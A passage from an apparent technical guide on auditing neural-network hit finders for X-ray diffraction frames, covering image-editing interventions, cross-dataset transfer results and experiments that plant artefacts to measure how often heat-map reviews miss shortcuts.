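The third result may only be a reason to pause, because changing the disputed region of the image can show which method was right. The other results count against the heat-map method itself, and choosing more attractive frames or a different colour scale won't fix it. None of the results shows that the hit finder relies on a shortcut, since a sound classifier can have a misleading map.

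## Testing the classifier by changing the image or the experiment

The most direct way to find out whether a hit finder uses the Bragg spots is to remove them from the image and run the hit finder again. This is an intervention, a controlled change to an image that tests whether the classifier's output changes. A heat map describes one calculation on one frame, so the auditor has to infer how the classifier would respond to a different frame. An intervention measures that response, and it works on misses too.

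Heat maps are still useful for deciding what to change, because nobody can try every possible edit. If the maps of several weak hits highlight the same tile border, the auditor should edit that border first. The auditor should still test suspect features from the original list that the maps don't highlight, since a map can miss a feature that affects the classifier's output.

### A two-by-two test

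The auditor needs four versions of each frame to separate the effect of the spots from that of the water ring. The numbers below are invented and show the mean hit probability over many frames.

| | With water ring | Without water ring |
|---|---|---|
| With spots | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Without spots | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Adding spots raises the probability by 0.62 with the ring and 0.59 without it. Adding the ring raises it by 0.35 with spots and 0.32 without them. The classifier therefore relies on both, and the ring has more than half as much influence as the spots.

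An auditor who removed only the spots would see the probability fall from 0.97 to 0.35 and might approve the classifier. A heat map could be just as reassuring, because the ring's effect is spread over so many pixels that each pixel's share may be too faint to see.

The auditor should report how often the decision changes as well as the change in the mean, because the same mean score can correspond to different numbers of discarded hits. For spots without a ring, the mean was 0.62. If every frame scored 0.62, the classifier would keep them all. If 62% scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0, it would discard 38% of the hits.

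A feature may also barely change a probability that is already near 0 or 1. The log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], avoid this problem, and in a two-class network they equal the difference between the class scores. If every frame had the mean probability for its version, the spots would add about 4.0 to the log-odds and the ring about 2.9. If these contributions add up, a faint crystal whose spots add only 2.0 would have a hit probability of about 0.2 without the ring and 0.8 with it. The experiment would then keep the frame only if the ring were present.

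### Removing the spots

Replacing spots with black squares would create new sharp edges. A better edit makes each spot look like the background around it:

1. Mark the spot pixels and widen the mask to include the blurred edge of each spot. On the Rayonix, spots in LN84 often cover 10 to 30 pixels, so a margin suited to the CSPAD would leave bright rims behind.
2. Replace each marked pixel with a value drawn at random from unmarked pixels in the same frame at the same distance from the beam. This preserves the ring's brightness and its graininess, which an average would smooth away.
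3. Draw only from pixels recorded under the same conditions. In LN83 and LN84, this means the same side of the belt's shadow. In LG36, some pixels recorded at low gain, and Ke and colleagues multiplied their values by about seven, so the noise differs between the two kinds of pixel.
4. Repeat all the preprocessing. Editing the processed image would leave the halos that the contrast step creates around bright spots, and the network could still use them.

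On the Rayonix detector, light from one X-ray photon spreads over several pixels, so the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated. Copying a small patch of background preserves this correlation better than sampling each pixel's value separately.

The auditor then makes the same edit where there are no spots. Rotating the mask around the beam centre keeps every hole at the same distance from the beam, and the auditor can try different angles until the mask avoids the spots. The effect of the spots is

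Δ = *p*(control edit) − *p*(spots removed)

If the probability is 0.93 after the control edit and 0.30 after the spots are removed, Δ is 0.63. If each edit lowers the probability to 0.30, the network is responding to the editing itself, and the test provides no evidence about the spots.

Removing the spots a few at a time shows where the decision changes. With Ke and colleagues' labels, a frame should become a miss when fewer than four visible spots remain. If the decision changes at two spots in frames with a strong ring and at nine in frames with a weak ring, the ring is shifting the threshold. Removing all the spots at once might not reveal this.

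Deletion and insertion tests use a heat map to choose the order of the edits. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records the hit probability after each step. An insertion test starts with a frame that has no content and restores pixels in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which for *K* equal steps is roughly

*A* = (1/*K*) Σₖ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability after step *k*. A good ranking should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

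Deletion and insertion tests evaluate the map along with the classifier, and they can disagree when a frame has redundant spots. The toy hit finder from "Producing the heat map" adds one point per spot, up to a maximum of ten. On a frame with 50 spots, its score does not drop until the 41st deletion, but it reaches the maximum after only ten insertions. A perfect ranking of the spots therefore looks poor in the deletion test and excellent in the insertion test. An auditor should also run both tests with pixels ranked by brightness, since that ranking would find most Bragg spots without any information from the network.

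### Adding spots to misses

For misses, the auditor adds spots instead, as in the reversed occlusion test in "Producing the heat map". The positions and strengths of the spots can come from a simulated crystal or from a real hit in the same run. For a detector such as the CSPAD, which records X-rays directly in its pixels, the new value of pixel *i* is

*x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *g* × Poisson(*λ*ᵢ)

Here *λ*ᵢ is the number of photons expected from the added spots, *g* is the detector reading per photon, and the Poisson draw gives the random variation in photon counts. The original frame already contains the background's noise, so the auditor adds noise only for the new photons. The auditor should also cap values at the detector's maximum, because the brightest real spots saturate the detector.

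The simulation should draw the photons first and then blur them, to match how the Rayonix detector spreads light. Blurring first and then drawing each pixel separately would make the spot too grainy.

The reading per photon also varies widely between datasets. For their spot finder, Ke and colleagues used 15.64 units per photon for LG36 and 0.19 for LO19. Twenty photons in one pixel would therefore add about 313 units in LG36 but about 4 in LO19. A spot copied between these datasets without conversion would be far too bright or invisible.

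As a control, the auditor spreads the same number of photons smoothly around the beam. If this also changes the classification from miss to hit, the network is responding to total brightness. Adding a jet spike with the same number of photons tests whether any sharp, bright feature is enough to change it.

### Swapping the background and masking artefacts

A background swap puts the spots from one image onto the background of another. The auditor estimates the background under each spot from nearby pixels, subtracts it, and adds the remaining spot signal to a miss from the same run. Using misses with different ring strengths gives several versions of the same crystal pattern.

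The transferred spots carry some noise from their old background. To test whether this noise affects the classifier, the auditor can first move the spots to a miss whose ring is as strong as the original. If the noise doesn't matter, the probability should barely change. A stronger background can also hide faint spots, so the comparison should include only frames in which an expert could still count enough of them.

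The auditor masks the tile borders on a CSPAD frame by replacing the bright double rows with values from just inside the tiles. As a control, the auditor replaces strips of the same size in the middle of the tiles. If only the first edit changes the output, the network is probably using the borders.

The belt shadow in LN83 and LN84 is harder to remove. Multiplying the shadowed half by a constant restores its average brightness but leaves it noisier than the clear half, because fewer photons reached it. Adding a second shadow to the clear half is easier. If the belt transmits 80% of the X-rays, the auditor estimates the photon count in each pixel and keeps each photon with a probability of 0.8. This lowers the brightness and leaves approximately the right noise. The auditor should count any spots that disappear in the new shadow as lost when working out the correct answer.

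### The objection that edited frames are unnatural

The main objection to these tests is that the network was not trained on edited frames. Its output might change because the edited frame is unlike the training frames, and not because the edit removed a feature the network normally uses. A control edit helps, but it may make the frame unusual in a different way. For example, filling 40 small holes changes a frame differently from erasing an entire water ring.

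One response is to retrain the network on edited images, so that they are no longer unusual for it. *Remove and retrain* (ROAR) deletes the pixels that a heat map ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the edited images, and measures how far accuracy drops. It then compares this drop with the drop from deleting pixels at random.

However, the new network may solve the task differently from the original. Suppose the original hit finder used only the spots. A new network trained on images without them might learn to use the water ring and do almost as well. The small drop in accuracy would show that the ring can predict the label, but would wrongly suggest that the original network didn't need the spots. The new network can also use the holes left by the removal. If the edited hits contain 40 small holes in a lattice and the edited misses contain a few scattered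 ones, it can recognise the lattice from the holes. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since five levels of removal, three rankings and five random starts require training 75 networks.

*Remove and debias* (ROAD) keeps the original network and makes the deleted pixels harder to recognise. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise (noisy linear imputation). When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves a set of linear equations to fill them together. This suits single-pixel spots well, because their neighbours contain only background.

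Imputation works badly when a map marks only part of a spot. Suppose a spot covers 3 × 3 pixels, each with a brightness of 110, on a background of 10. If the map marks only the central pixel, all its neighbours have a brightness of 110, and the imputation restores the spot almost perfectly. Filling the whole water ring gives too smooth a result, because it averages distant edge pixels. The added noise should match the photon noise at the filled pixels' distance from the beam. The auditor can check the filling by training a small classifier to distinguish filled patches from untouched ones. If it succeeds, the filling left traces, although the hit finder may not respond to them.

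A simulator can produce all four versions needed for the two-by-two test without any image editing, by simulating the same pulse with and without a crystal, and with and without water. *The Pixel Anomaly Detection Tool* presents simulation as a possible way to obtain training frames with exact labels, and exact labels also help in an audit. However, all four versions may differ from real frames. The random forest in *DeepFreak* did very well on simulated frames and very badly on real ones, so a classifier may respond differently to simulated water and real water. Before running the test, the auditor should check that the hit finder has similar error rates on simulated and real frames from the same kind of experiment.

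The experiment can supply some of the versions. Running the jet without crystals produces frames with a ring and no spots, and moving the jet out of the beam produces frames with neither. Spots without a ring are harder to obtain, but mounting crystals on a support with very little liquid would come close. These frames are real, though changing the mount may introduce artefacts.

Spot removal, a background swap and a simulation each address a different weakness, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a good result from one. If all three show that the ring raises the hit probability by about a third, the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of editing.

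### Running the classifier on another experiment

A transfer test runs a trained classifier on data from another detector, sample or delivery system. It changes many features at once and uses only real frames, so the objection about unnatural edits doesn't apply. Ke and colleagues carried out a large set of these tests, and the table below gives their success rates. "Rayonix" means LN83, LN84 and LO19 combined.

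| Training frames | Tested on Rayonix | Tested on LG36 | Tested on L498 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayonix | 92% | 12% | 41% |
| LG36 | 33% | 96% | 30% |
| L498 | 67% | 85% | 82% |
| Rayonix and LG36 | 94% | 91% | 54% |
| Rayonix, LG36 and L498 | 91% | 94% | 74% |

They also tested networks within the Rayonix group:

| Training frames | Tested on LO19 | Tested on LN83 | Tested on LN84 |
|---|---|---|---|
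| LO19 | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| LN83 | 91% | 96% | 90% |
| LN84 | 74% | 92% | 90% |

How bad the 12% is depends on what counts as a success. When Ke and colleagues describe training, they use "success rate" for the share of frames that the network correctly classifies as a hit, maybe or miss. The transfer tables probably use the same measure. With hits and maybes merged, the LO19 network correctly classified 94.8% of the frames with crystals and 96.0% of the misses, so its overall accuracy on two categories must lie between those figures. Its success rate is lower, at 93%, probably because calling a hit a "maybe" counts as an error, even though the program keeps both kinds of frame. Small differences between training runs could also contribute.

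The published figures also limit how the Rayonix-trained network could have failed on LG36. The LG36-trained network was right on 91.1% of the hits and maybes and 98.2% of the misses. For its success rate to round to 96%, misses must make up at least about 62% of the test frames:

0.62 × 98.2% + 0.38 × 91.1% = 95.5%

A program that always answered "miss" would then score at least 62%. The Rayonix-trained network scored 12%, so it must have classified at least four-fifths of the misses as hits or maybes. This assumes that both results come from the same test frames, which seems likely.

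The number of hits it lost remains unknown. In a set of 1,000 frames with 620 misses, 260 hits and 120 maybes, a network that called every frame a "maybe" would be 12% accurate. It would keep every frame with a crystal but waste storage on the misses. A network that correctly rejected 120 misses, kept the other 500 and discarded all 380 frames with crystals would also be 12% accurate, but it would leave the experiment with no crystal data. Transfer results should therefore give the rates for hits, maybes and misses separately.

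Within the Rayonix group, Ke and colleagues suspect that the LO19-trained network did worse on the other datasets because of the delivery method. LO19 used a liquid jet, while LN83 and LN84 used a conveyor belt. But the LN83-trained network scored 91% on LO19, so changing from belt to jet did little harm.

Spot density fits the pattern better. LO19 has sparse spots, LN83 has an intermediate density and LN84 is crowded. Transfers to and from the intermediate dataset scored 85% to 92%, while transfers between the two extremes scored 65% and 74%. With only three datasets, this is no more than a plausible explanation, but an auditor could test it by removing spots from LN84 frames until they are as sparse as LO19 frames.

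A classifier can therefore do poorly on a new experiment because the real spots differ in size or spacing, even if it uses no shortcut. One that does use a shortcut can still do well if both experiments share it.

### The unresolved question of the tile borders

Ke and colleagues suggest that their networks learned to ignore the CSPAD's tile borders, but they also blame the tile geometry for the Rayonix-trained network's poor performance on LG36 and L498.

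These explanations can both be true. The Rayonix has no tiles, so only a network trained on CSPAD frames has a chance to learn that tile borders are irrelevant. The borders are sharp and bright, and the Rayonix-trained network may have kept so many LG36 misses because it mistook the borders for diffraction.

The rest of the table is harder to explain this way. If the LG36-trained network ignores tile borders, their absence from Rayonix frames should not affect it, yet it scored only 33% on those frames. It also scored only 30% on L498, which came from the same type of detector as LG36. In contrast, the L498-trained network scored 67% on Rayonix frames and 85% on LG36. Something besides the tiles must have caused much of the error.

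There are several possible explanations. Spots are larger on the Rayonix, which was used in air, while the CSPAD was used in vacuum. LG36 also used X-rays of about 7.1 keV, compared with 9.4 to 9.8 keV for the other datasets, which changes the spacing of the spots. In LG36, other equipment shadowed the strip of chips at the bottom of the detector. Many LG36 misses also have no water ring, so the network trained on LG36 may treat any frame with substantial scattering as a possible hit. This last explanation is speculative, but a background swap could test it.

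Three edits would settle how much the tiles matter:

1. *Add tiles to Rayonix frames.* Copy the CSPAD's gaps and bright borders onto them and run the Rayonix-trained network. If the tiles caused its failure on LG36, its success rate should fall well below 92%.
2. *Remove tiles from LG36 frames.* Fill the gaps and borders with realistic background at the same distance from the beam and run the same network. Its success rate should rise well above 12% if the tiles were to blame.
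3. *Give the filled LG36 frames to the LG36-trained network.* If it really ignores the tiles, it should still score about 96%.

Each edit needs a control that changes the same number of pixels away from the borders. Adding the gaps and the bright borders separately would show which matters. If the Rayonix-trained network stays at 92% with tiles added and at 12% with them removed, tile geometry is a poor explanation for the failed transfer.

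Anyone could attempt this with public data. The Coherent X-ray Imaging Data Bank entry (CXIDB, 2018) lists the frames from LG36, L498 and LN84 among its files, and Ke and colleagues have published their preprocessing and classification scripts.

Retraining can raise the success rate on a new dataset without showing why the original network failed on it. Adding LG36 frames to the Rayonix training set raised the success rate on LG36 from 12% to 91%. Networks trained on only 100 images from the combined datasets scored 91% on Rayonix frames and 95% on LG36. The retrained network might have learned to ignore the tiles, to recognise smaller spots, or to use the missing water ring in LG36, and the success rate doesn't show which. The benefit also didn't extend to L498, where the network trained on Rayonix and LG36 frames scored only 54%.

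### Transfer with simpler inputs

Rahmani and colleagues tested a classifier that receives a summary of each frame instead of the whole image. A program called ORB finds key points, which are pixels much brighter or darker than a circle of pixels around them, and describes the area around each one. The summary counts the key points of each type. The classifier scored 89.7% to 96.5% when trained and tested on the same dataset, but only 67.1% to 80.1% when tested on a different one. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in detectors, delivery methods and other conditions.

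The labels may have caused some of the errors when a classifier was tested on a different dataset. Rahmani and colleagues tried labels from a human, from the DIALS spot finder and from a count of ORB key points. Their transfer table probably uses the ORB labels, because its same-dataset scores match their ORB results and differ slightly from their results for the other two. The minimum number of key points for an ORB hit was 25 in LN83, 30 in L498 and LN84, and 40 in LO19. A frame with 35 key points would be a hit by the LN83 rule but a miss by the LO19 rule. A classifier that perfectly learned one rule would therefore make errors under the other, even if the images looked alike.

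*Robust image descriptor for machine learning based data reduction in serial crystallography* tries to make transfer easier by restricting the input further. The method, MP-FAST, subtracts a typical background, the median of recent misses at each pixel, and looks for pixels that are bright compared with their surroundings. It then divides the frame into eight regions and gives the classifier only the number of these peaks in each region. The table compares the average results for three methods.

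| Method | Same dataset, all four | Different dataset, all 12 pairs | Different dataset, six Rayonix pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues' network | not given for all four | not given | 82.8% |
| ORB | 92.9% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| MP-FAST | 95.1% | 89.4% | 91.6% |

MP-FAST lost less than six percentage points on average when the dataset changed, while ORB lost more than 18. Its biggest advantage over the convolutional network came when both were trained on LO19 and tested on LN84, where MP-FAST scored 93.3% and the network 65%. The comparison probably favours MP-FAST somewhat, because confusing hits with maybes appears to count as an error in the network's success rate.

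The paper swaps the training and test datasets when it cites the earlier transfer table, so it understates the network's difficulty. It gives 91% and 74% as the results of moving from LO19 to LN83 and LN84, but those are the results on LO19 for networks trained on LN83 and LN84. The LO19-trained network scored 85% on LN83 and 65% on LN84.

A classifier that receives only eight peak counts gets no information about the smooth part of the water ring, the belt shadow or the overall brightness, so it has fewer shortcuts. It can still misclassify a frame if the peak finder counts grains in the ring or a jet spike as peaks. The better transfer results are consistent with the idea that irrelevant features hurt the other methods, but they don't prove it, because MP-FAST also changes how the background is removed. Training the convolutional network on frames with the same median background subtracted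 would separate the two effects. The tests also did not include LG36, the dataset on which the Rayonix-trained network performed worst.

An auditor can learn more from transfer tests that change one thing at a time. LN83 and LN84 share a detector and a delivery method but contain different proteins, and the convolutional network scored 90% or more whether it was trained on LN83 and tested on LN84 or the reverse. LG36 and LN84 both contain photosystem II but come from different detectors. Ke and colleagues report only the pooled Rayonix result for that change of detector, so the most useful missing test is a direct transfer between LG36 and LN84, repeated with the tile borders filled in.

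## Measuring how often the audit misses a shortcut

An audit that finds no shortcut in a hit finder is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that was there. An auditor can measure this by running the same audit on classifiers with a shortcut deliberately planted in their training data, and on classifiers without one. The first group gives the audit's detection rate, and the second gives its false-alarm rate.

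### How to plant a shortcut

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose an artefact, such as a small bright mark, and add it to most of the training images in one class and few in the others. Train several networks on these images from different random starting weights.
2. Train clean networks of the same design.
3. Check that the planted networks use the artefact and that the clean ones don't.
4. Compute heat maps of the same images for every network. Ask reviewers who don't know which networks are which to flag any that rely on a shortcut.
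5. Count how many planted networks the reviewers flagged, and how many clean ones they flagged by mistake.

The check on the networks is necessary because a network may ignore an artefact even when it predicts the label. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a measure called the spurious score:

*s* = P[*f*(*x* with artefact) = *c* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *c*]

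Here *f*(*x*) is the class that the network assigns to an unmarked image *x*, and *c* is the class that the artefact accompanied in training. The score is the share of images that switch to class *c* when the tester adds the artefact. A network counted as relying on an artefact if its score exceeded 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

For a hit finder with an artefact planted in the hits, the tester would add the artefact to 1,000 misses that the network rejects. If the network now keeps 930 of them, its score is 0.93. The tester should also remove the artefact from hits, because a network that depends on it may discard hits that lack it.

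Networks that score between 0.1 and 0.85 fall into neither group. A real hit finder might use the water ring only in close decisions, which would give it an intermediate score. Detection rates for networks that rely heavily on an artefact are therefore probably higher than they would be for real hit finders.

The reviewers must see the same images for every network. If images with the artefact appeared only with the planted networks, a reviewer could score well by spotting the artefact in the image and ignoring the heat map. Some of the clean networks should also be trained on images in which the artefact is equally common in every class, so that it is present in their training data but doesn't help predict the class.

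### Shortcuts that reviewers can see

An early experiment used a shortcut that covered much of the image. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned them.

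They computed maps with 15 methods and compared each map with two reference masks, using the image-similarity measure SSIM. The first mask gave all the importance to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second mask weighted the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this mask.

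The higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem. An edge filter would score well too, because its output for a bamboo forest would be nearly the same with or without a dog in front of it. All the scores come from the network that had learned the backgrounds, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog images with the classifier's predictions and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend it for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With either gradient maps or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both.

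Most participants noticed that the second classifier's maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly. For example, the medians for a classifier trained on wrong labels were 1, 2 and 1. But participants rejected them mainly because they could see wrong predictions, and a classifier with a shortcut usually predicts familiar images correctly.

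### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The 2022 study tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut that the reviewer didn't already suspect. The team used three artefacts as shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They planted these in hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They trained five networks for each condition.

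The table shows some of the SSIM scores for the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored close to the gradient map throughout.

| Comparison | Desired result | Tag: gradient map | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient map | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
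| Planted network's map of a marked image, against a mask of the artefact | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Planted and clean networks' maps of unmarked images | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Planted and clean networks' maps of marked images | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A reviewer who already suspects the tag can choose images that contain it and compute maps for the class it appeared with, and these maps highlight the tag. The same approach fails for blur, which has no outline of its own and changes texture over a wide area.

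However, the size of the gap between tag and blur is uncertain. A table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison of the maps with masks of the blur, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

If the reviewer doesn't suspect anything, the available images may not contain the artefact. The gradient maps of unmarked images differed considerably between planted and clean networks, with a similarity of only 0.37 for the tag. The tag may not be the cause, because two clean networks with different starting weights might also have dissimilar maps, and the published tables don't include that comparison. In a real audit, the reviewer also has no matching clean network to compare with. The paper's conclusion that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag is therefore reasonable, though the scores alone don't establish it.

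False alarms were a problem even for the tag, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network relies on it. Across the three tasks and four heat-map methods, the clean networks' maps had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 with the tag's mask, and the planted networks' maps scored only 0.08 higher on average. For gradient maps of the dog photographs, the clean networks scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the planted networks.

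The team also tested explanations that aren't heat maps. For TCAV, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag. The method measures whether a class score would rise if the network's internal features were more like those of the examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but was poor at detecting the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, TCAV couldn't distinguish networks with a planted shortcut from clean ones. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and blur.

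Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The team told some of the people, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Planted, not told | Planted, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
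| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the participants who used TCAV and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the planted classifiers. This is correct if rejection means a median rating below 3. But the SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat. Participants who saw them rated the planted classifiers one point lower than the clean ones, while those who saw only predictions did not. A facility still can't decide from a rating of 3 whether to use a classifier. Telling participants about possible shortcuts didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating further, so giving reviewers a list of possible shortcuts may not be enough unless they also test each one.

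*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing explanations of every type on this task. Even if a score shows that explanations differ between affected and clean networks, a reviewer with only one network must be able to recognise the difference without seeing the other.

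### Maps highlight conspicuous marks anyway

The false alarms on the hospital tag suggest that a mark may attract a heat map simply because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained networks in three conditions:

- *Confounded*: 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the class.
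- *Balanced*: half of each had the watermark, so it predicted nothing.
- *No watermark*: none of the training pictures had it.

The AUCs of the confounded networks fell sharply when the watermark no longer predicted the class, which confirms that these networks used it as a shortcut.

| Training condition | AUC on confounded pictures | AUC on balanced pictures | AUC on pictures without watermarks |
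|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Clark and colleagues then made two versions of each test picture, with and without the watermark, and computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, deconvolution, and Gradient SHAP. For each map, they calculated the enrichment in the watermarked area, much as an auditor would for a spot mask.

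In all three training conditions, enrichment was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in enrichment, depending on the method. Training in the confounded rather than the balanced condition explained only 2% to 3%. The confounded networks had slightly higher enrichment on average, but the difference is far too small to help someone looking at a single map.

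An edge filter, which doesn't use the network, also gave the watermarked area more weight when the watermark was present, and so did the picture's raw brightness. To separate the effects of edges and brightness, the team reversed the numerical encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The picture and its edges were unchanged, and the retrained networks performed as well as before. But the watermark now lowered the enrichment for Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, so those methods evidently depend heavily on the numbers used to represent brightness. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance, as the edge filter did.

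A related experiment used brightness as a diffuse shortcut. The team took 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.968 on similar ones but only 0.643 when brightness no longer predicted the class. The team then measured the share of importance that the maps assigned to lightness rather than to hue or saturation. For every method except deconvolution, this share was larger in brighter pictures, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness.

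The paper concludes that a map depends mainly on how conspicuous the structures in an image are, and much less on what the network has learned. The results for the networks that never saw a watermark in training don't fully support this. Their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.847 on the confounded pictures, so the watermark probably disturbed their output, in which case a faithful map should highlight it. The balanced networks are a better test because the watermark barely affected their AUC. But they might still have used watermarked pixels as suppressor variables, to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath it.

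The team also discarded the maps' signs, which the randomisation tests had shown to be informative for integrated gradients. They used one type of convolutional network and each method's default settings, and did not test Grad-CAM. Other maps might therefore give better results. But an auditor who uses the methods they tested can't tell from a highlighted mark whether the network relies on it as a shortcut.

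The heat map from Lapuschkin and colleagues might therefore have highlighted the copyright mark on horse pictures even if the classifier hadn't relied on it. Their conclusion that the classifier used the mark still holds, because they confirmed it by editing the pictures.

### What people learn from a map

People may find a map useful for one task and still miss a shortcut. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) divided 166 people into groups that saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. LIME alters parts of the image and marks the sections that most affect the output. The participants' tasks included estimating how accurately a classifier would sort images of a given class.

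Grad-CAM improved the participants' performance most, while guided backpropagation got the best scores on mathematical measures of map quality. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. Some of these measures were related to how well people understood the classifier, but better scores often went with worse understanding. An auditor therefore can't choose a map for human reviewers by its mathematical scores or by asking the reviewers which one they like.

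Estimating accuracy is also a different skill from finding a shortcut. A hit finder that relies on the water ring may be very accurate on frames from a familiar run, so a reviewer who correctly predicts its accuracy could still approve it. Kares and colleagues cite earlier work in which Grad-CAM helped people predict the output of one classifier but not of two others, so results for one hit finder may not apply to another.

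Plausible maps can also accompany wrong answers. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,528 integrated-gradients maps from three networks, using VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. In false positives where the network reported the wrong abnormality, the maps still had 9.8% more of their mass on real abnormal regions than expected by chance.

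For one network, 51.4% of the missed abnormalities were "attentive" errors, which apparently means the map highlighted the abnormality but the network didn't report it. These included every enlarged heart that the network missed. Even when the predictions were correct, the highest share of map mass inside the boxes was only 15.3%. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a map and a box shouldn't count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. The equivalent problem in crystallography is a map that marks the Bragg spots in a hit that the classifier discards.

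The study measured the maps and not people's reactions to them, so it doesn't show how many reviewers would be misled. The team's method of selecting maps also excluded three important conditions, including collapsed lungs.

### What a pass is worth

In an invented example, reviewers examine the maps of 20 hit finders with a planted shortcut and 20 clean ones. They catch 12 of the planted shortcuts and wrongly flag 6 of the clean hit finders, so the detection rate *d* is 60% and the false-alarm rate *a* is 30%.

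Suppose that one hit finder in five has a shortcut before anyone audits it. Among 100 hit finders, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a shortcut | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Clean | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Of the 64 hit finders that pass, 8 have a shortcut. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 12.5%. In general, if the probability before the audit is *π*, then

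P(shortcut | pass) = *π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *a*)]

A flag raises the probability that a hit finder uses a shortcut to 12/36, or about 33%, so two out of three flagged hit finders are clean. It therefore makes sense to run an intervention on a flagged hit finder before deciding whether to reject it.

The reviewers would have to catch about 97% of shortcuts to lower the probability from 20% to 1% with the same false-alarm rate. The starting probability also matters. If half of all hit finders had a shortcut, one that passed the audit would still have a 36% chance of having one. The auditor can measure *d* and *a* by planting shortcuts, but has to estimate *π* from the training data and from experience with similar classifiers.

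Forty networks are too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 39% to 78% for the detection rate and 15% to 52% for the false-alarm rate. A pass would lower the probability of a shortcut to 6% at the favourable ends of both intervals, but would raise it to 24% at the unfavourable ends, because reviewers would then flag clean networks more often than networks with planted shortcuts. Reviewers who assigned the 18 flags at random would catch 12 or more of the planted shortcuts about 6% of the time.

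Asking more people to review the same 40 networks would show how much reviewers disagree, but it wouldn't replace training more networks. With 100 networks containing planted shortcuts and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%.

An overall detection rate can also hide a complete failure on one kind of shortcut. Suppose the reviewers caught 9 of 10 compact artefacts and 3 of 10 diffuse ones. A pass would then lower the probability of a compact shortcut from 20% to 3.4%. The probability of a diffuse shortcut would stay at 20%, because the detection rate for diffuse artefacts would equal the false-alarm rate.

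### A trial with diffraction frames

A trial for hit finders should include both compact and diffuse artefacts. The expected results in this table are predictions based on the studies above and on how the maps work.

| Planted artefact | Extent | How to plant it in the hits | What a reviewer would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pixel cluster | Compact | Brighten the same 3 × 3 pixels in most hits and few misses | A sharp dot on a pixel-level map, easily mistaken for a Bragg spot |
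| Jet spike | Compact | Add a streak near the beam centre | A highlighted area that overlaps the spots |
| Brighter tile border | Long and narrow | Raise the border pixels of one tile | A straight line on a pixel-level map, which should be easy to recognise |
| Stronger water ring | Broad | Add photons smoothly around the ring | A faint band, or nothing |
| Higher background level | Diffuse | Add the same average number of photons everywhere | A uniform tint, or nothing |
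| Slight blur | Diffuse | Soften the whole frame | Highlighted spots, much like the map of a sound hit finder |

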